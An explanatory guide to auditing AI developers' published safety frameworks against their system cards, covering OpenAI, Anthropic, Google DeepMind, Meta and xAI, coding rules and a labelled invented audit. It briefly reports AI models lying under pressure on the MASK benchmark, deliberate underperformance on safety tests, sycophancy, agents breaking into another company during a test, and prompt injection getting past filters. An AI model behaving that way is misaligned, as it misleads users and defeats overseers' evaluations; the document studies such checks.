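At the Seoul summit, companies also promised to set risk thresholds in their frameworks and to follow them. An auditor can easily check whether a framework exists and when it appeared. For example, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft in February 2025, which was largely placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. But the companies named no tests at Seoul, so an auditor has to look for those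 in the frameworks.

### What the companies' own documents contain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its models before release and during development in three "tracked" areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical in self-improvement is to let OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. This criterion specifies a metric, a threshold and a duration, though only OpenAI's staff could measure it. The High threshold in the same area is defined much more loosely, as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer.

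OpenAI also has "research categories", such as a model's tendency to underperform deliberately on safety tests. For these, it promises only to get better at understanding and measuring the danger and to share summaries "where feasible", so an auditor cannot call a missing result a broken promise.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each take a different approach, at least in the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind covered five areas and described levels of danger in words. One level, for example, is a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale". Gallagher quotes its promise to run new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google and its critics have disagreed about whether one update met that description.

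In one scenario Meta described, small groups of low or moderate skill can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work in biology. This gives a tester a good idea of what to measure but no pass mark, since "consistently" could mean seven times in ten or nineteen times in twenty.

xAI came closest to a registered outcome. It named MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies, and set a limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. An auditor could code that in a minute. Even so, xAI later argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding, and on its first page it wrote of thresholds that it "may utilize". An auditor's list should therefore record which models each promise covers.

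Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Its most precise promises are about reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. If it later departs from the safeguards described there, it will report the change, generally in the next Risk Report. An auditor should therefore read each report for both results and new promises.

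Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for security, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), safeguards and policy. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. This goal looks more like a registry entry than any other promise here. It is for Anthropic's internal method to do at least as well by 1 January 2027 against its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic said it would judge this in a written comparison of the two sets of findings and that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

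Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows the goal's original wording beside the outcome. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. For the comparison with bounty hunters, it used bug bounties run against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The original goal also covered chemical weapons and referred to the bounty hunters' "current" abilities, presumably those of February. These differences may not matter, but an auditor would want to ask about both, and can do so only because Anthropic kept the original text. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

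Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to satisfy California's SB 53, the *Frontier Compliance Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework* respectively. OpenAI's document also serves as its public summary for the European code of practice.

| Source | Dated before results? | Specific? | Complete? | Archived? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | Yes, July 2023 | Names kinds of testing, no pass marks | No | One text | Voluntary |
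| Seoul pledges | Yes, May 2024 | Promises thresholds, names no tests | No | One text | Voluntary |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | For models after April 2025 | Thresholds mostly in words; tests left to staff | Three tracked areas | Old version online; change log with a reported gap | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | For models after version 3.0 (2025) | Levels in words; vague trigger for new tests | Five areas | Numbered versions | Voluntary |
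| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | For later models | Detailed scenarios, no pass marks | Two areas | Not assessed here | Voluntary |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework | For models after August 2025 | Named benchmark and limit | Two broad areas | Draft and later version | Voluntary, with "may" |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, but five versions in 2026 | Exact on reporting, no named tests | All public models, some internal ones | All versions and a change log | Voluntary |
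| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Each goal has its own date | Often has a method and deadline | Public copy redacted | Old goals kept with original wording | "Not hard commitments" |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Only for plans about the future | Varies | Public copy redacted | Dated reports | Anthropic must report departures |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | For models since about January 2026 | Risk tiers | Thinner than the policy | Not assessed here | Required by California |
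| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | For models after May 2026 | Tiers in words | Four areas, none tiered for manipulation | Outsiders save its web page | Written for California and the EU |

None of these sources has every property. The most specific promises, xAI's benchmark limit and Anthropic's jailbreak goal, are voluntary, while the documents that companies write for regulators are among the vaguest. This is probably because a company that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it.

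### Turning a policy into a checklist

Anthropic's section on Risk Reports is a good passage to practise on because much of it can be listed as items that an outsider could check.

| Item | What Anthropic must publish | When | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Risk Report | Every 3–6 months | Yes, from the dates |
| 2 | Coverage of every public model as of a stated date | The date must fall within 30 days of publication | Yes, from release dates |
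| 3 | Capability and alignment test results for each covered model | In each report | Whether there are results, but not whether they are the planned ones |
| 4 | The remaining risk for each danger in the policy | In each report | Yes |
| 5 | A separate analysis of a newly released model | When Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than any it has analysed | Partly, because Anthropic makes the judgement |
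| 6 | A note of each redaction | In each report | Only for the redactions it marks |

The auditor can then work out how many assessments each report should contain. The policy lists four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If Anthropic had six public models on the coverage date, the report would need 6 × 4 = 24 assessments. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so one passage may cover several of the 24. An auditor should count each of these assessments as covered and record the justification.

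An auditor may need exact publication dates to tell whether a developer met a deadline. Anthropic published its initial Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, so if it published none in between, the gap is close to the six-month limit.

However, items 3 and 4 do not name any specific test. They are promises to report something on a topic, like a trial registered as measuring "depression", so Anthropic could satisfy both and still leave out its least reassuring results.

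Some sentences can't be coded. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says its risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI would comply with this sentence whether it tested a model every week, once or never. An auditor should copy such sentences onto a separate list and publish it with the others, as Pellat and colleagues did with imprecise trial registrations. Readers can then see how much of a framework the auditor could check.

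Other sentences sound precise but leave out details an auditor needs. In the same document, OpenAI describes tests with performance levels that it has "pre-determined" to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A registry would record those levels, but OpenAI does not give them alongside the promise or name the tests. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI gives a sensible reason for using judgement, which is that some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. But it could use judgement and still publish the levels.

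Even a promise with a number in it can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one of its thresholds partly as AI compressing two years of past progress into one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that people could have read this as doubling the pace of progress or as doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the pace. In April it clarified that it meant the pace. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Progress is then 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Doubling the pace therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, not the 18-fold gain a reader might get by doubling nine.

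### Why Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance

Anthropic's policy was closer to a trial protocol until October 2024, when the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. According to its change log, tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and the company's best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic still says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests it will use to determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

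An AI benchmark can become too easy within a year, which is a serious argument against fixing tests years ahead. The same argument would usually be weak in medicine. The Hamilton scale for depression, for example, was as usable at the end of Study 329 as at the start. But the argument doesn't rule out listing the tests for a particular AI model a week before running them.

Anthropic's experience with its first policy also shows why companies may prefer looser wording. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which it lists on the same updates page. It finished one round of testing three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In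 one area, the tests were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it disclosed them voluntarily, which few companies would do. Its new policy also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped both the fixed margin and a rule on how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic said that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet predict safety margins reliably, which may well be right. But outsiders could see a three-day delay only because Anthropic had promised a specific interval, and a company that removes such numbers from its promises will have fewer lapses to report.

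### The 2025 assessment of company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI published a score, the supporting quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anyone can therefore dispute a particular judgement, as with COMPare's coding sheets.

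Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

Companies would gain much less in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and is the area that matters most for an audit. The median there was 17% and the combined best practice reached only 28%, compared with 20% and 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that ways of analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be invented.

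Stelling and colleagues' main finding for auditors is that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major decisions, such as whether to pause development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

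The benchmark behind these percentages comes from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that companies may do more or less than they write down, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also cover much more than testing, so a company could raise its total by appointing a risk officer without naming any more tests. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% is out of date.

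### Finding the version in force

The equivalent of a pre-trial plan for an AI model is the framework in force when testing started or, failing that, when the developer released the model. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A model released on 15 May would come under version 3.2. Eleven days later, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who used the newest version would therefore apply a threshold that did not exist when the model came out.

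Anthropic makes this mistake easy to avoid. Its updates page lists each version with its effective date, often with a "redline", a copy that marks the changes. But the page has redlines only for small updates, not for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the policy's change log covers version 3.0 in two sentences and a link. An auditor has to compare the versions herself to find the most important changes.

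Anthropic also declares changes alongside its results. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes near the start how the policy has changed since the last report, including the revised thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Trial authors following CONSORT do much the same. Still, Anthropic had revised the automated research threshold only in July. It said that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a model should not count as crossing the threshold if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The clarification is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had already seen how its newest models compared with the old wording.

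An auditor shouldn't rely on a developer's own list of changes, as OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework shows. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the new version as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with clearer guidance on testing and disclosure. The new version removed persuasion from the tracked areas, which Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported as the company no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI declared this change and explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz found this reason unconvincing in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

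Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out another removal that the company's list of changes did not mention. OpenAI had committed to safety tests on fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. According to Adler, the new version no longer required these tests, which help to show what a model could do for someone who trained it to cause harm. If he is right, an auditor who read only the list of changes would have missed the removal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, found the new one clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

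Anyone can repeat the comparison, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is still on the company's server. AGORA, an outside archive of AI policy documents, also has the text. An outside copy is better evidence, because a company can replace or delete a file on its own site.

Some outsiders save copies automatically. ConductAtlas (2026) stores company policy pages with the time and a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. If anyone later changes the text, the hash no longer matches, so the copy can prove what the page contained at that time. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the service flagged a change to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only a link to a news article had changed. The saved page contained just eight sentences, so it cannot have included the full framework. An auditor should therefore save and hash the policy documents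 themselves, not just the web pages that link to them.

### The pause pledge

The most discussed revision came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the company's promise to pause. Version 2.2 (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise went back to the first version in 2023.

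Anthropic now promises to delay only models that cross its automated research threshold, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. An outsider can hardly code any of this, because the triggers depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

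The company explained the change, so an auditor should record it as declared. Anthropic argues in the policy that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

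Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have to stop while its competitors carried on, so its testers had a strong reason to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

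This is a good argument, since a company may report its results more honestly when an alarming one does it less harm. But Karnofsky's reason also supports keeping the consequence and having someone else run or judge the tests. For much the same reason, we do not let drug companies decide whether their own drugs are safe to sell. Anthropic alone could not have set up an outside body to do this for the whole industry, and it now says that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments.

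Other companies have retreated too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk, and its reviewers include several prominent critics of the industry, so their judgement is not neutral. The dated versions of each company's framework are better evidence than the reviewers' grades.

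### One company, two frameworks

Auditors face another problem when a company has two frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its main policy to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, the compliance document is much thinner than the main policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She complains that the detailed promises in the main policy have no legal force. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, that the compliance document has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 expects frameworks to cover internal use.

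Anthropic says in its main policy that it wants to keep that document focused on the most serious risks. The law defines catastrophic risk with specific numbers, while Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning. That explains why Anthropic might want two documents, but not why the legal one should contain less.

OpenAI's two documents overlap more. OpenAI (2026) announced its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Both state the threshold for helping novices with biological threats in the same words. The Preparedness Framework lists the required safeguards next to that threshold, while the equivalent table in the Frontier Governance Framework has only a description and some examples. But the Frontier Governance Framework has a wider scope, because it counts a risk as severe at more than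 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The legal document also brings back manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, where it was called persuasion. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means OpenAI could publish a system card with no manipulation test and still keep to both frameworks.

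An auditor should list the promises from both the legal document and the voluntary one, and note which document each promise comes from. The voluntary document has the more detailed commitments but leaves out the risks that the company has to address by law.

### New promises since the summer of 2026

Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced many of their new safety promises outside their frameworks. OpenAI did so in August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together.

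On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added guidelines for written safety arguments before any frontier training run of this kind continues, and said that a framework to codify them was in preparation. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that models must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

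Anthropic's chief executive took a similar route in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which has a section on the company's new voluntary actions. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models and has delayed the training by at least six weeks. If the policy does not include those standards, its change log will not record later changes to them.

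These posts are public and dated, so any test they promise counts as an evaluation commitment. An auditor should save the posts the day they appear and list them separately, because a company can edit or abandon a blog post without issuing a new version.

Events can also bring existing promises into effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This second-hand account is only a lead, but if the activated part is the automated research threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model that meets it and has major redactions. An auditor who had listed that promise and its condition in July would know to look for the review.

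## Comparing a system card with the promises, step by step

An auditor with a dated list of promises can check a system card against it in eight steps: choose the releases, freeze the list, collect the documents, code each promise, list the unplanned results, have a second person code everything, let the developer reply, and publish the sheets. Nearly every step involves a choice between reasonable options, and it is better to make that choice before seeing which option favors the developer. Most examples here come from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, because it named its benchmarks and set numerical limits on two of them.

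### Choosing releases and freezing the list

The auditor should choose the releases before reading any of their cards. The simplest rule is to take everything from a fixed period, as COMPare did. Checking only each company's most capable model would save time, and most of the danger probably lies there, but it would have missed an xAI model that exceeded the company's own limit. In August 2025 xAI set its 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. Over the next three months its flagship scored 49%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model, scored 47%, according to Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. A small coding model scored 71.9%, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). One of these three releases therefore failed, but an audit of flagships would have found no failures, and an audit prompted by news about the coding model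 would have found a failure rate of 100%.

The auditor also has to define what counts as a release. "Any model that customers can newly select" is easy to apply and covers small updates. The auditor should keep models without a card in the sample and code every promised disclosure as omitted. Otherwise a developer could escape the audit by publishing nothing.

The next step is to copy the promises word for word into a list, then save and hash it before opening a system card. xAI's other limit shows why the order matters. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) promised that the company would deploy only systems that answered fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI later reported that Grok 4.1's filter for such questions missed 3% of the biology ones, but 20% when they came with a prompt injection, text written to hijack an AI system. xAI did not specify whether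 the limit covered questions with an attack attached, so a coder who has seen both figures can make xAI pass or fail by choosing how to read the promise.

The two figures also measure something slightly different from what xAI promised, because the model may still refuse a question that the filter misses. With 20% getting through, the model would have to refuse more than three quarters of those questions to bring the overall answer rate below 5%, and xAI gave no combined figure. A coder working from the framework alone would probably mark the limit as codeable for plain questions but too vague for attacks.

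One sentence in a framework can contain several promises, so the auditor needs a rule for splitting them. An auditor who splits them too finely can count one gap many times, as happened when COMPare recorded 21 new outcomes because a trial's registry entry lacked time points. With broader items, the auditor can miss an absent result because another result in the same item was reported. A fair compromise is one checklist line per test per model, with a note where the model comes in several modes.

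It is harder to decide whether to treat the tests in a developer's previous card as promises. The developer never promised to repeat them, but readers come to expect them, and a developer could quietly drop a test after a bad result if nobody kept track. These tests belong on a separate list, outside the score.

Using the wrong version of a framework is an easy mistake. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), which proposes a way to score safety documents, reports checking its research dossier against the original sources. The dossier had dated OpenAI's framework five months too late and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's when version 3.1 was current.

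### Collecting the documents

The auditor needs the card, its appendices, any reports it links to and all later versions. For example, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (a name xAI now trades under) exists in at least two versions with different section numbering.

Companies can also change results after publishing them. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and revised it five days later, listing four corrected results, including the one for MASK. The changelog omits the old figures, so only someone who saved the first version can tell which way the MASK score moved.

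The auditor can code the first version of the system card, which shows what customers could read on the day of release, and record any later corrections beside it to be fair to a developer that fixed a mistake. The auditor can also set a cut-off, say 30 days after release, to decide which other documents count.

### Coding each promise

Each promise then gets one of five codes. The examples come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), except for the last.

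| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The promised test appears, with the measure and conditions promised | A score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges |
| Declared change | The developer states the departure and explains it | No MASK score for the version that runs several agents at once, because the test's instructions interfere with theirs |
| Silent change | The test appears, but something about it differs and the developer does not say so | A "modified version" of MASK, with no account of what xAI modified |
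| Omission | The result is missing, without explanation | No score on BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure |
| Too vague to code | Careful coders could disagree about whether the developer kept the promise, whatever it published | The 1-in-20 limit, for questions with an attack attached |

A developer could object to two of these codes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which was in force when Grok 4.20 came out, lists BioLP-bench among the company's benchmarks but allows xAI to revise the list. xAI had not revised it, so BioLP-bench still counts as an omission. The code for the modified MASK test is more debatable. xAI disclosed that it had modified the test but did not describe or explain the change, and readers need that information to know whether the score can still be compared with the limit.

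The auditor must decide how much a developer has to say for a change to count as declared. SpaceXAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that it had scored WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with its safeguards on. In the two earlier cards, xAI had tested models without safeguards. SpaceXAI disclosed the new condition but not that it was new. A lenient coder would accept this, because the company hid nothing and anyone could compare the cards. But someone who reads only the latest card would not know that there was anything to compare, so the stricter rule is better: the developer must say that something changed. (No framework promised this particular test for Grok 4.5, so the example only illustrates the rule.)

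Samadi's rules for missing information are useful here. A promise is excluded from the count as "not relevant" only if it falls outside the document's stated scope. A result the company has but did not publish earns little or no credit. A redaction can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why. In the five-code scheme, an explained redaction counts as a declared change.

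A promise that sets a limit needs two lines on the sheet, one for whether the developer published the result and one for whether it respected the limit. A developer can publish a result that exceeds the limit.

### How a test can change without notice

A developer can keep the name of a test and change almost everything else about it. The most useful way to catch this is to compare the scores that successive cards report for the same older model. xAI's Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards both list nine scores for Grok 4's dangerous capabilities. Eight are identical, and the ninth, on a virology troubleshooting test called VCT, fell from 60% to 55% even though Grok 4 had not changed.

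The likely reason is that xAI used a different version of the benchmark. For Grok 4.1, it said it used only VCT's text questions. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't repeat this, so xAI may have added the questions with images. That would make the test more complete, but a reader who sees 61% for Grok 4.1 and 54% for Grok 4.20 may conclude that the newer model knows less virology, which doesn't follow.

The metric can change too. For Grok 4.20, xAI measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the share of answers that changed when a user suggested a wrong one, and got 4%. For Grok 4.5, it switched to an internal test, measured the average drop in accuracy, and got 0.01%. Swapping one wrong answer for another raises the first figure but not the second. The change in test and metric may account for much of the difference between the two results.

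Thresholds are harder to check because many developers do not publish them. If a company raised an internal threshold from 40% to 60% after its model scored 50%, it could truthfully report that the model had not reached the threshold, and outsiders would have no way of knowing that the threshold had changed.

It also matters which version of the model was tested. xAI properly disclosed that it ran the dangerous-capability tests for Grok Code Fast 1 on a "near-release checkpoint" and the honesty test on the final one. Without that disclosure, a reader would have assumed that both sets of results applied to the released model.

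The effort put into testing is easy to overlook. A model may look less dangerous than it is if testers give it little time to think, poor tools or few attempts. SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.5's results at "high" thinking effort, which was then the maximum. Grok 4.6 has a higher setting, but SpaceXAI still reported its honesty, sycophancy and weapons-refusal results at "high". On a circuit-design benchmark in the same card, the higher setting raised the score from 53% to 60%. A similar gap on a test of weapons knowledge could determine whether a model crossed a threshold.

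Finally, a developer may test a model with safeguards on instead of off. Grok 4.5 scored 87.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions with safeguards on, and Grok 4.20 scored 90% with them off. Grok 4.5 may have slightly less chemistry knowledge, or the safeguards may have blocked a few answers.

A developer that followed the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues would reveal most of these changes. They also ask developers to describe the techniques they used to draw out a model's abilities, and to state whether they registered in advance which results would prove their conclusions wrong. An auditor can add the checklist's items to the sheet as columns and leave a cell blank where the card omits the information.

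### Unplanned results, second coders and replies

COMPare counted undeclared new outcomes as discrepancies. Extra safety tests are mostly welcome, though, and counting them against a developer would discourage it from testing more than it promised. But an unplanned test can also draw attention away from a missing one. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reported three of the four benchmarks listed in its framework for dangerous capabilities and added four others. One of these, ProtocolQA, covers the same subject as the missing BioLP-bench but is multiple choice, whereas BioLP-bench asks for open-ended answers. The auditor should list unplanned results separately, leave them out of the score and note any that could be mistaken for a missing test.

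Next, a second person codes everything separately rather than checking the first coder's sheet, because people tend to agree with an answer that is already in front of them. This takes twice as long, but it lets the auditor measure how often the coders agree. Both should work from the original documents. Gallagher, for example, wrote that Grok 4.1 had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the limit, but 49% is the rate of dishonesty. Units can also mislead. xAI printed MASK scores as 71.9 in one card, 0.27 in another and 0.67% in a third. A coder who copied only the digits would think the third score was worse than the second, when it is about forty times lower.

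The auditor then sends the draft to the developer, whose staff may be able to point to a result published under another name. Such results caused both of COMPare's known errors. The developer could also respond by delaying the audit or editing the card, so the auditor should save every page before sending the draft and set a deadline, perhaps two weeks. The auditor should change a code only if the developer points to something it published before the cut-off. If the developer sends a result it had not published, the auditor still records the omission and prints the result beside it.

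Last, the auditor publishes the sheets, with the promise, the matching passage of the card, both coders' original codes, the final code and the developer's reply. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* is a precedent. For every question about xAI's openness, it gives the score, the reason for it and the rule for earning the point. Readers need this detail to find the auditor's mistakes, though publishing only the totals would be less work and would start fewer arguments.

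### An invented audit

The following audit is invented, and so is the developer. The auditor finds 25 promises and two coders check them against one system card.

| Code | Number of promises |
|---|---|
| Reported | 11 |
| Declared change | 2 |
| Silent change | 3 |
| Omission | 4 |
| Too vague to code | 5 |
| Total | 25 |

Declared changes count as kept, as they did for COMPare, so the developer kept 11 + 2 = 13 promises. That is 65% of the 20 codeable promises (13/20). Across all 25 promises, the rate could be anywhere from 52% (13/25), if the developer broke all five vague ones, to 72% (18/25), if it kept them all. The auditor should report the 65% together with this range.

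The range also guards against an obvious way to game the audit. Suppose that before its next release the developer rewrites the four omitted promises in vaguer language and changes nothing else. Nine promises are now too vague to code, and the developer keeps 13 of the remaining 16, so its rate among codeable promises rises to 81%. The bottom of the range stays at 52% because the developer still keeps only 13 of all 25 promises. The top rises to 22/25, or 88%, and the wider range shows readers that they know less about how many promises the developer kept.

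To measure agreement, the auditor compares the codes that the two coders gave before they discussed them, here simply as discrepancy (a silent change or an omission) or no discrepancy:

| | Coder B: discrepancy | Coder B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: discrepancy | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Coder A: none | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of 20 promises, or 85%. Some of that would happen by chance, even if each coder handed out codes at random in the same proportions. Both would say "discrepancy" 8/20 × 7/20 = 14% of the time and "none" 12/20 × 13/20 = 39% of the time, so chance alone gives 53% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

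κ = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders then discuss the three disputed promises and decide that one is a discrepancy, which brings the total to the seven in the first table.

With only 20 promises, 0.68 is a rough figure. If coder A had joined coder B in marking one more promise as not a discrepancy, kappa would have been about 0.78. The calculation also starts after the coders have settled which five promises are too vague. They may well disagree most about vagueness, so the auditor should calculate a separate kappa for that judgment across all 25 promises.

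### xAI's limit on lying

In MASK, testers give a model a reason to lie, ask for its beliefs under neutral conditions, and compare its answer under pressure with those beliefs. xAI counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The remaining answers include cases where the model dodged the question or had no settled view, so they are not all truthful.

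xAI published its limit on 20 August 2025. Its card for Grok 4, which scored 43%, has the same date in its file name, so the company probably knew that its main model would pass. The limit was therefore a real test only for later models:

| Model | Date of card | Share of answers that were lies | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
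| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, one agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | Revised 17 August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Six days after xAI published the limit, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it by almost 22 points. In the model's card, xAI suggested that the cause might be safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent. It also wrote that the result was not a serious concern, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher took this as a claim that the limit did not apply, and argued that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own. But xAI does not mention the limit in the card or claim an exemption from it. It also wrote there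 that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

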